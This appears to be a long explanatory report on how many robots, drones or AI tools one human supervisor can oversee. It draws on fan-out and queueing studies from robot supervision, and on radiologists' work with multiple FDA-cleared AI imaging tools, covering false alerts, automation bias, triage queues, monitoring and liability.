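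Olsen and Wood instead calculated fan-out by dividing "activity time" by interaction time. Activity time runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. If the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, activity time is neglect time plus interaction time, and fan-out is the same as before. If the robot stops working during the interaction, activity time is only neglect time, and the pipeline operator can keep six drones working instead of seven.

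Interaction time is harder to measure because most of it happens in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to help, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. Only the last is easy to observe. So they gave each person 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and counted how many were active on average. They could then work backward from that average to the effort each interaction took.

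In one experiment, robots had to search a maze. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, better ones bounced off and kept trying, and the best planned a way around it. Groups of eight people raced each other for cash prizes.

| Average number of active robots | Dense obstacles | Fewer obstacles | Dense obstacles, smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
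| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

With the same commands, fan-out (the number of robots one person can control at once) ranged from about one to nine. Better planning by the robot made the largest difference, and easier terrain helped the best robots most. On the smaller display, people had to scroll to see the whole maze, which alone reduced the planning robots' fan-out by about a fifth. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, the average number in use fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because a fast robot reaches its next obstacle sooner.

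In earlier trials, Olsen and Wood paid people simply for taking part, and many supervised fewer robots than they could have. Fan-out rose when there were prizes to win, so fan-out measured in a competition may be a poor guide to how many robots an operator would supervise in the sixth hour of a night shift.

Crandall and colleagues found a way to estimate both times without a full team of robots. They had 40 students guide a simulated robot and made them leave it at intervals to do arithmetic or guide a second one. They could then measure how quickly a neglected robot's performance fell and how long a person took to restore it after thinking about something else. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot that followed a list of waypoints still performed at about 40 percent of its capacity. Robots that needed joystick steering or an instruction at each junction had fallen to or near zero.

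They then used measurements from 13 people to predict how 24 others would do with three robots each. The predictions were mostly close and ranked the possible teams in almost the right order. In the hardest mazes, people with the less capable robots did better than predicted. They parked the robots in different areas, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest, so they were supervising fewer robots than they had been given. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, which meant the robots' jobs were not really independent.

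### Adding the time a vehicle spends waiting

People can switch quickly between complex problems, but they solve them one at a time. A vehicle in trouble may therefore have to wait, and Cummings and Mitchell identify three causes. The operator needs time to get her bearings and decide what to do. She may be busy with another vehicle, so that a queue forms. Or she may not have noticed that the vehicle needs her. They count the first delay as part of interaction time and add the other two as waiting time (WT):

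FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each pipeline drone waits 20 seconds before the operator begins to help it, the fan-out falls from seven drones to four (120 / 40 + 1).

Even a perfectly attentive operator will have queues, because several drones can need attention at once. Suppose that 120 and 20 seconds are averages and that the actual times vary at random. This is a standard problem in queueing theory, usually described as one mechanic looking after several machines, and its solution gives the following figures.

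| Drones | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before she starts to help |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 11 seconds |
| 5 | 64% | 16 seconds |
| 6 | 74% | 23 seconds |
| 7 | 81% | 32 seconds |

With seven drones, a drone that needs help waits longer on average than the help takes. Yet the operator is idle for almost a fifth of the shift, because requests come in clusters with gaps between them. A manager who saw only the idle time might conclude that the operator could take on an eighth drone. If a drone then hit something while waiting, the log would record a late response by the operator, although the delay came from the number of drones her employer had assigned her.

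Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed markedly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. By that rule, this operator should supervise no more than five drones.

A weakness of the corrected formula is that waiting time depends on the number of vehicles, so a planner has to assume a number before calculating how many one operator can control. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not an exact prediction.

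### Twelve people with four drones each

To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell built a simulation in which one person supervised four identical, independent drones flying planned routes with deadlines. The operator watched their progress, changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered occasional questions from a superior. Twelve people took part, most of them officers or officer cadets, and nine had flown aircraft. After at least 90 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

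The participants used four versions of the display, three people to each:

- a table of times and next actions;
- a timeline that showed the same information as colored bars;
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them;
- the timeline with "management by exception", in which the computer carried out certain actions by itself unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds.

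When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured delays from the harder session into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the display. The fall was smallest under management by exception, which should have nearly eliminated queues, but operators still overlooked vehicles that needed their attention.

Lost awareness caused most of the delay, accounting for 63 percent of waiting time in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, an operator forgot about a drone and left it circling, or let one fly into a danger area without trying to redirect it. Queues caused much less of the delay. Designing faster controls would shorten the queues but would not help when an operator has forgotten a drone.

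The software recorded lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was not doing anything, so someone who thought about the problem for ten seconds before touching the mouse would have looked the same as someone who had not seen it. The researchers also could not separate the time people spent reorienting themselves from the rest of the interaction. With only three people per display, one unusually forgetful participant could have changed the comparison, as Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge when they warn against generalizing. The broad result, that unnoticed problems caused more delay than queues, is more believable than either percentage.

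Under management by exception, an operator who works on one drone for more than 30 seconds can miss another drone's entire veto period, a problem the capacity figures do not capture. The computer then treats her silence as permission, and she has formally allowed an action she never considered. A 30-second veto period gives her a real chance to intervene when she supervises one drone, but each additional drone makes it more likely that she will be looking elsewhere when the period begins.

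### Timelines, and a warning that took over

An operator reading a table has to find and compare two entries to notice that one drone arrives at 10:42 and another at 10:43. On the timeline, each drone had its own row covering the next 15 minutes, so two bars in the same column meant two jobs at once. She could see a conflict coming without doing any arithmetic and plan for it.

That is a good argument for timelines, but the experiment gives it little direct support. People who used the plain timeline spent about as long on each problem as people who used the table. Interactions were shorter only with the two versions that had more automation.

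The version that warned of busy periods dimmed the rest of the timeline and suggested changes to reduce later work, such as moving one drone's deadline. Accepting a suggestion removed that conflict but sometimes created another. The suggestions unexpectedly added to operators' immediate work. Operators became fixated on perfecting the schedule and neglected what the drones were doing at that moment. In the harder session, their drones waited in queues longer than the drones of operators with the plain timeline, and they clearly struggled to manage all four.

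*Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar tradeoff with much simpler warnings. The researchers asked 22 people, mainly students, to keep simulated robots on their planned paths, and analyzed the results of the 21 who tried. Each person supervised three robots and then six, or the reverse, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes at a time. Every five seconds one robot began to stray. If the participant didn't steer it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped completely. The warning was an orange icon beside the robot's name in a list next to the map.

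| | Three robots | Six robots |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per session | about 30 | about 30 |
| Problems per robot | about 10 | about 5 |
| Effect of warnings on complete stops | not significant | median fell from 2 to 0 |

The total number of problems stayed the same, so the experiment tested how hard it was to find the robot in trouble, separately from how often robots needed help. With six robots and no warnings, people took longer to react, so more robots had time to correct themselves. Participants rated the robots as more capable when there were six, and some said they trusted the robots more after seeing them recover. But the robots all followed the same rules, and part of the difference arose because people had been too slow to intervene. An overloaded operator could therefore come to trust a system more because they reacted too slowly to step in before it recovered.

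Warnings solved the search problem but drew many participants' attention away from the map. More than half said that when they had warnings, they watched the list and used the map mainly to steer a robot back. Several lost their overview of the other robots. One described responding to a warning at once, then returning to the list to find that a different robot had strayed. This did little harm in this task because the robots did not affect one another and the warnings were always right. If the robots could collide, or the warning system could miss a fault, a person who looked only at the list would have no way to notice either problem.

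Five participants suggested putting the warnings on the map itself. Bahodi and colleagues agree that designers should avoid separating warnings from the map, and propose teaching people to scan the whole display regularly, as pilots do with their instruments. They did not test either idea. Their sessions also lasted only two and a half minutes, which is too short to show how people would treat the orange icon after seeing it for a month.

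### When the computer keeps proposing new plans

In newer systems, the operator gives a group of vehicles a list of tasks instead of directing each vehicle. Planning software divides the tasks among the vehicles and proposes a new schedule when conditions change. The operator compares the proposed schedule with the current one and accepts, edits or ignores it. Each proposal interrupts the operator, so the designer has to choose how often the software makes one.

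*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2013) examines how faster replanning affects the workload and performance of a person supervising a network of dissimilar vehicles. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes an experiment on this question in which 33 people each completed three ten-minute sessions. The software prompted them to review a plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds (20, 13 or 5 reviews per session). Hart lists the experiment among those in which performance fell sharply under high workload.

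People who reviewed plans when the software prompted them did better than those who followed their own timing. But at the slowest rate, even those who usually complied opened the planning screen more often than the software asked them to. They were not comfortable waiting two minutes. Hart wanted to know what would happen if the wait lasted for hours.

### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Hart slowed the same simulation down so that the vehicles moved a tenth as fast and took almost an hour to cross the map. The software prompted participants to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group, and only four new objects appeared in four hours. Participants sat three to a room in a mock command center, each with four vehicles, and could use the internet and their phones, read books and talk to one another. Of the 39 people tested, 30 produced usable data. Participants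 received $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

The required work took up 1.87 percent of the session, or about four and a half minutes. The fan-out formula would imply that people this idle with four vehicles could supervise more than 200. But they were busy for 11.4 percent of the time, about 27 minutes, because they created extra search tasks and revised plans without being asked. All three groups ended up busy for about the same share of the time, regardless of how often the software prompted them.

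Video recordings showed that the operators concentrated on the screen for an average of 34 percent of the session and watched it while doing something else for 22 percent. For the remaining 44 percent, about an hour and three quarters, they were not looking at it. The most common distractions were reading, homework, email and phones. Concentration declined from hour to hour, which is broadly consistent with the older vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited.

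Participants who concentrated more tended to perform better, but the correlation was modest and only marginally significant. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013), the journal version of the study, reports that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best participant, who was only 1 percent behind the best, was distracted for almost a third of the session but kept returning to the screen often enough to help when the software needed input.

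More activity did not always help either. People who interacted more with the simulation found new objects sooner, but the software then tracked the objects already found less well. It could largely do this tracking by itself, and some of the work that people invented to stay alert interfered with it.

These results suggest that employers need not forbid operators to look away, and that regular checks may be more realistic than four hours of unbroken attention. They do not show that distraction is safe, because the vehicles were so slow that responding a minute late probably did little harm. A fault that left only 30 seconds to act would have been a much harder test, and a single missed emergency would barely change an average over four hours. Hart's participants also competed for a prize and came for only one session, while an operator at work does the job every night.

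Alerts could bring a distracted person back to the screen. In Cummings (2013), *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, participants completed one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help people who were distracted much of the time, but perhaps not those who could stay focused. An employer who wanted to alert only the distracted group would have to monitor everyone's attention, and operators might reasonably object to that.

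An operator can miss a problem because they have too many vehicles to watch or too little to do. Adding vehicles to prevent boredom is risky because the workload can change suddenly. Four slow-moving vehicles may need nothing for an hour, then all need help in the same minute if the weather worsens.

### Why dissimilar systems break the formula

Most of these experiments used interchangeable drones, but the warehouse supervisor's systems differ from one another, so putting their average times into the formula can give an absurd answer. Suppose she has three systems with the following times.

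| System | Can be left alone for | Needs attention for |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery agent | 600 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Camera monitor | 300 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Driverless carts | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

The average neglect time is 310 seconds and the average interaction time is 30 seconds, so the formula gives a fan-out of 11. But even these three systems are too many for the supervisor, because one job can last longer than another system can go without attention. Whenever she spends a minute on a rebooking, the carts are left unattended for twice as long as they can be. This happens even though the three systems together need only about 40 percent of her time.

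Crandall and colleagues offer a better test for mixed teams. A planner checks whether each system can be left alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others, rather than averaging across systems. The carts fail this test. The supervisor's set of systems could pass if the delivery agent let her review a booking in short steps, or if somebody else watched the carts. Like the original formula, the test assumes the systems are independent, so it does not cover a camera error that changes what the carts do.

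Mixed teams also require more attention than expected from a simple average. Nehme and Cummings compared four teams of three vehicles in a computer simulation with a simulated operator. Each interaction took 10 seconds on average. The last column below gives the total share of the operator's time that the three vehicles would need without delays.

| Team | Neglect times in seconds | Average | Share of operator's time |
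|---|---|---|---|
| Three identical vehicles | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 43% |
| One replaced by a needier vehicle | 30, 60, 60 | 50 | 54% |
| One replaced by a less needy vehicle | 60, 60, 120 | 80 | 36% |
| Three different vehicles | 30, 60, 120 | 70 | 47% |

The team of three different vehicles did worse than the team of identical vehicles, and its operator was busier, although its vehicles could be left alone for longer on average. Nehme and Cummings attribute this to the time lost switching between unlike vehicles and tasks. Judging by the table, a second reason may be that the vehicle that needs help every 30 seconds adds more work than the one that needs help least often saves.

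Variety did not always hurt performance. The team with one vehicle that needed less attention did about as well as the team of identical vehicles when the operator attended to vehicles only when they needed it, and better when the operator attended to them too often. In most of the teams, attending too often made performance worse because it kept the operator busy and left other vehicles waiting. Serving the most important vehicle first instead of the one that had waited longest made no significant difference, possibly because a queue of three is too short for the order to matter.

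The study had no human participants, and the simulation's results followed from its designers' assumptions. They assumed that switching takes time and that operators lose awareness when they are busy much more or much less than half the time. Both assumptions are plausible, but the researchers guessed the sizes of the effects and planned to check them against human subjects. The study is a reason to distrust any single number for a mixed team, including rules of thumb about how many coding agents a programmer can run, though it does not provide a better number.

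### Two operators sharing the same vehicles

In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested whether adding a second operator helps when one person has too many vehicles to supervise. The 48 participants, 16 working alone and 32 in pairs, searched a simulated site for hidden hazards. They used either 6 robots that searched buildings or those 6 plus another 8 that swept the ground outside. Partners saw the same map, could exchange written messages, and could each command any robot.

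In the version with only indoor robots, a person working alone kept 3.5 robots active on average, while each member of a pair kept 2.2 active, or about 4.4 per pair. Pairs found 7.1 hazards on average and individuals found 5. In the mixed version, pairs had only a small advantage in the outdoor search, with 30.5 finds against 28. A manager who looked only at output might well decide that the second operator wasn't worth the salary.

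The task explains part of this. There were only five buildings to search, and the remaining outdoor hazards became harder to find as the easy ones ran out, so extra attention could improve the results only a little. But in the mixed version, members of pairs answered 42 percent more questions on a side task than people working alone, and they reported less mental effort and 27 percent less time pressure. Most people working alone felt they had been at least somewhat unsuccessful, while most members of pairs were satisfied. The pairs had spare attention, which in a real operation they could use to deal with new problems.

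Many pairs divided the work by type without being told to, with one person taking the outdoor robots and the other the indoor ones. Pairs that divided the outdoor robots more unevenly tended to find more outdoor hazards (a correlation of 0.89), but there was no such pattern indoors. Specializing spares each person some switching between unlike tasks, so it is a natural way to handle mixed teams. However, the study had 16 pairs, half in each version, so the correlation is based on eight data points, and more capable pairs may have been more likely to divide the work this way.

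Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to study the value of spare attention. In their model, operators achieved most when they kept about half their time free and used some of that time to improve robots that were already doing acceptably. Two operators with five robots each did better than one operator with ten, even after a 20 percent deduction for the effort of communicating. The result depends on the assumption that extra attention improves a robot until it reaches its best performance. But Hart's participants sometimes made things worse by intervening more, so operators may do better to keep free time in reserve than to use it for adjustments.

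Larger operations can pool all their operators, as a call center does, so that the next free person takes the next vehicle that needs help. This evens out the work if requests come at different times, but not if a whole fleet of robotaxis needs help at once. Pooling shortens the queue, but each request takes longer to handle because the operator has not been following the vehicle and must first find out what it was doing.

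Sharing vehicles also makes it less clear who is in charge of each one. In the experiment by Whetten and colleagues, partners could give the same robot opposite orders, and the robot followed whichever came last. An operator could therefore send a robot away from danger and turn to another task without knowing that her partner had sent it back. Both partners could also leave a robot unwatched, each believing the other was watching it. A pair needs a visible record of who is in charge of each vehicle, and a deliberate handover when that changes.

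## Doctors working with many single-purpose AI tools

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, already oversee mixed sets of AI systems of the kind that the fan-out formula handles badly. A hospital might, for example, buy four tools from four companies. One looks for blocked arteries in patients who may be having a stroke, another looks for bleeding in the brain, a third marks lung nodules (small spots that may be cancer), and the fourth marks fractures on X-rays. A radiologist still reads every image, decides whether the tools are right and signs the report.

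The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI medical devices it has authorized. The September 4, 2026 update has 1,614 entries, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The total has nearly doubled since the end of 2023. Radiology accounts for about 76 percent of the devices. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms.

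About 97 percent of these devices reached the market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker does not have to show that patients do better with the device.

### How results reach the radiologist

The hospital's computers pass each new scan to the tools that accept that type of image. A detection tool marks the image, for example with a box around a nodule, and a diagnostic tool may add a score or a label. A triage tool changes the order of work. According to *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), it either flags a suspicious scan or moves it up the reading list, ahead of the scans it classifies as normal.

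The FDA has cleared more than 87 AI triage tools, most of which look for a single condition (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*). A patient with a suspected stroke often has brain scans both with and without contrast dye, so two tools may both produce results for that patient.

### How false alerts add up

A tool's specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged. If *n* independent tools each have specificity *s*, all of them stay silent on a healthy patient with probability *s* multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one false alert is therefore:

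1 − sⁿ

| Tools examining the patient | Specificity 90% | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 10% |

Ten tools that each correctly raise no alert for 95 percent of healthy patients (a specificity of 95 percent) would together raise at least one false alert for 40 percent of them. To keep the combined figure at 5 percent, each tool would need a specificity of about 99.5 percent. Mastrianni and colleagues, who work at the FDA, averaged the published results of 12 cleared tools for blocked brain arteries and 12 for brain bleeds, and found average specificities of 91.4 and 93.4 percent. By the same calculation, a healthy patient examined by one average tool of each kind has about a 15 percent chance of a false alert.

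The errors of real tools are not independent. Movement during the scan, a metal implant or an old scar may cause several tools to make mistakes at once. Companies may also have trained their tools on similar images, which could lead to shared mistakes. The share of healthy patients who get a false alert would be 5 percent if the ten tools always made their mistakes on the same patients, and 50 percent if no two tools ever did.

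The radiologist's workload hardly depends on whether the tools err on the same patients. Among 100 healthy patients, ten tools with 95 percent specificity produce 50 false alerts on average, whether these fall on five patients or on 50. But shared errors are harder to catch, because a radiologist who sees two tools flag the same spot may take the second alert as confirmation of the first.

### Why most alerts for a rare condition are wrong

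Even a good tool gives mostly false alerts if few of the people it examines have the condition. The average bleeding tool detects 93.6 percent of bleeds (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 6.6 percent of other patients. For every 1,000 patients, that gives:

| Patients with a bleed | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 59 | 61% |
| 10 | 9 | 65 | 13% |
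| 1 | 1 | 66 | 1% |

The last column is the positive predictive value. A hospital moves down this table when it buys a tool for its emergency department and later runs the same tool on every outpatient head scan, or when it keeps adding tools for rarer conditions.

### What false alerts do to attention

Alarm fatigue means that people respond more slowly to alarms, or stop responding, because so many are false. Hospitals had this problem before they had image-reading AI. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the drug safety alerts in computerized ordering systems. Many alerts did not matter for the patient concerned, so some of those overrides were sensible and the figures do not measure fatigue directly.

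The evidence on radiology AI consists largely of radiologists' own accounts. *Emergency Teleradiology* (2022) describes a tool for detecting brain bleeds that a group of remote radiologists built for their own use. Its sensitivity was 97 percent and its specificity 85.3 percent. It occasionally caught a subtle bleed that a radiologist had missed, but otherwise it helped only on extremely busy days. Its false alerts were usually "irksome and distracting," though later versions of the tool did better.

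*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists in the same line of work, found similar complaints, including false alerts caused by image artifacts, late results, second-guessing and extra communication. Late results can be especially disruptive because the radiologist may have to reopen a scan she has already reported. Neither source shows how often radiologists ignore a true alert after a run of false ones, which is the harm that matters most. Refinery standards limit how many alarms reach one operator, but the FDA clears each tool separately and sets no limit on the total number of alerts.

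### When the advice is wrong

A radiologist can also trust a tool too much. In an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) were, using a standard scale. They believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

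| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. But a hospital would probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong on 30 percent of cases, and radiologists who saw so many errors in practice might learn to discount it.

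Chen and colleagues compared AI-assisted reading with unassisted reading on 60 mammograms. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14. Hall reported in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) that, on the missed cancers, radiologists without AI had 32 percent higher sensitivity than those with it. Some radiologists apparently took the absence of a mark to mean there was nothing to find. This kind of error may be harder to avoid with several tools, because a radiologist has to remember what each one does not look for. For example, a clean result from a nodule tool gives no information about a broken rib on the same image.

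Wrong AI advice can also change a doctor's treatment plan without changing her reading of the image. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology trainees, some participants put a breast image in the correct category but were shown a wrong AI estimate of the risk. In 19.4 percent of these cases, they changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI, an effect that scoring only the categories would have missed.

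Some evidence points the other way. In many screening programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested using AI for the first reading. When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of making the right decision if that reading came from AI rather than a person. They were apparently more willing to contradict a machine than a colleague. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI, at 80.8 percent against 85 percent, because the AI raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

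### When tools for the same job disagree

A hospital might hope to catch errors by buying two tools for the same condition. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues tested seven commercial tools for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients at one British center. Only 72 of the patients had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the image. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection*, a report by a radiology news site, gives the results:

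| Measure | Lowest of the seven | Highest of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% |
| False positives beyond those in radiologists' reports | 10 | 2,039 |

The tools found between 15 and 56 of the 72 cancers. The lowest share of correct positive results for any tool was 1.5 percent, barely better than picking patients at random, since 1.4 percent of them had a visible cancer. Agreement among the tools was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three tools found more cancers than the radiologists' original reports did, and four found fewer.

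The results show that buyers can learn little about a product from the label "lung cancer detection". They do not show how doctors would have performed with the software, because the researchers tested it alone. All the images also came from a single X-ray system. Maiter and colleagues warned that radiologists "may be reluctant to overrule AI device results", partly out of concern about accountability, as Hall reported in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (2026).

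Somebody has to decide what to do when two tools disagree. Suppose each has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, and their errors are independent. If the hospital acts when either tool raises an alert, sensitivity rises to 96 percent but specificity falls to 81 percent. If it acts only when both raise an alert, specificity rises to 99 percent but sensitivity falls to 64 percent. The hospital could also ask the radiologist to settle each conflict. This protects accuracy best if she has the time, but it means the second tool adds to her work.

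### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for radiology AI comes from a trial in which one tool took over part of the work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software's rating of each mammogram determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas.

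*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, reports the final results of a study of mammography screening with and without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. In the interim results, radiologists had 44 percent less screen-reading work with AI, as Kohli noted in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (2026).

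The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings that the earlier screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 women against 93. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no worse on this measure, and it did. The difference of 11 women is too small to show that AI was better.

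These results are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. Dratsch and Chen put many AI errors in their test sets to measure the harm that each error does. In the Swedish trial, errors appeared only as often as they really occur, and the benefits outweighed them. The software's job was also favorable, because it examined one type of image for one disease and reduced the number of human readings where the risk was low. Adding a fracture tool to a radiologist's usual work may help detect more fractures, but she still has to read every X-ray and now has to check the tool's marks as well.

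### Putting several tools in one worklist

Companies such as Aidoc sell platforms that run many AI tools. The platform identifies the type of each incoming scan, sends it to the appropriate tools and shows their results in the radiologist's usual reading list, so she doesn't need a separate window for each product. The hospital can also decide in one place which results may interrupt her.

Mastrianni and colleagues note that there is no universal standard for combining triage tools, and they model two approaches. Under a "priority" rule, doctors read every flagged scan before any unflagged one, taking the flagged scans in order of arrival. Under a "hierarchical" rule, the hospital ranks the conditions by urgency, so a suspected blocked artery might go ahead of a suspected bleed. If two tools flag the same scan, the scan takes the higher of the two ranks.

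Neither rule makes the radiologist read faster. Suppose that she takes 30 minutes per scan on average, is busy 80 percent of the time and finishes each scan before starting another. The standard formula for a queue with two priority levels gives these average waits:

| Share of scans flagged | Wait if flagged | Wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 120 minutes |
| 10% | 26 minutes | 130 minutes |
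| 20% | 29 minutes | 143 minutes |
| 40% | 35 minutes | 176 minutes |

The average over all patients is 120 minutes in every row. Each new triage tool moves its own patients forward by moving others back, and its false alerts use up places near the front. This is a good trade if the patients who move back can safely wait, but some of them may have an emergency that no tool looks for.

Mastrianni and colleagues simulated such a case. One tool looked for blocked arteries and another for subdural bleeds, which lie under the brain's outer covering. No tool looked for subarachnoid bleeds, which lie closer to the brain and are also urgent. Patients with either targeted condition waited less, while those with subarachnoid bleeds waited significantly longer under both rules. When the researchers made the subdural tool less specific, it flagged some subarachnoid bleeds by mistake, and patients with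 those bleeds then waited less on average instead of longer.

The researchers checked their simulation against queueing theory but could not compare it with a real department. They write that clinical confirmation of a workflow with several tools and diseases is "not yet available", because a hospital would have to record every patient's conditions and the time of every step. No trial appears to have tested many radiology tools together, and most tools have not had a trial of their own. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Only the three in the title had studies of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

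Some newer products replace several tools with one model. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray product from DeepHealth that uses a foundation model to detect suspected abnormalities (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. A hospital with one such product has fewer contracts and fewer windows to manage. False alerts can still add up, because a model that checks a healthy patient for ten abnormalities has ten chances to be wrong.

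### Who checks a tool after the hospital buys it

An AI tool can become less accurate when a hospital replaces a scanner, starts serving different patients or installs an update. In the United States, suppliers must report serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but someone first has to notice that the tool contributed. Checking a tool's accuracy on local patients is largely up to the hospital.

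A decline in a tool's accuracy is hard to detect when the condition is rare. Suppose a tool that detects bleeds examines 50 scans a day and 1 percent of them show a bleed, or about 180 a year. If its sensitivity fell from 93 to 85 percent, it would miss about 27 bleeds a year instead of 13, which is roughly one more a month, spread across all the radiologists on the rota. A hospital with ten tools would have to look for ten such changes. It could compare each tool's results with the radiologists' signed reports and investigate when they begin to diverge. However, radiologists who have come to rely on the tool may repeat its mistakes, in which case the comparison would not reveal the decline.

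Harrison.ai, which makes one of the seven lung cancer tools that Maiter and colleagues tested, asked the FDA in October 2025 to rely more on monitoring after sale. Under its proposal, companies that already had clearance for a similar product could have skipped the 510(k) review for certain new ones if they monitored performance and provided training. The FDA refused in April 2026, citing among other reasons the variable performance of such devices, the risk of false results and the limitations of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). A final order followed on September 17 (康, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*, 2026), and hospitals now need to make sure they run the version the FDA cleared.

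Suppliers can get some updates approved in advance by including a plan for them in the original application. According to IntuitionLabs, 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. A hospital may therefore have one tool that changes under an approved plan and another that stays fixed until its supplier obtains a new clearance.

### Who is liable for a missed finding

In the United States, an injured patient can sue the radiologist for careless reading. The hospital may be liable as the radiologist's employer, or for choosing or configuring a tool badly. The patient can also sue the supplier over a defective product or inadequate warnings. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the FDA's strictest form of approval blocks most such claims under state law, but it had ruled in 1996 that 510(k) clearance generally does not. Suppliers of radiology AI are therefore mostly open to these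 claims, though they can answer that their instructions leave the decision to the radiologist. European product liability law, which expressly covers software sold from December 9, 2026, divides the risk differently.

Because few court decisions deal with radiology AI, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned the AI's error rates. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9 percent of participants held the radiologist liable, according to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an account of the study by the AI supplier AZmed. Participants judged the radiologist less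 harshly if they knew how often the AI was wrong, as AuntMinnie reported in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

If a tool's alerts are correct 13 percent of the time, as in the middle row of the bleeding example, a careful radiologist overrules about seven alerts for each one she accepts. A lawsuit would concern an alert she was wrong to overrule, and the jury would hear only about that one. The hospital may still have that alert on record, and a radiologist who knows this has a reason to order another scan for patients she believes are healthy.

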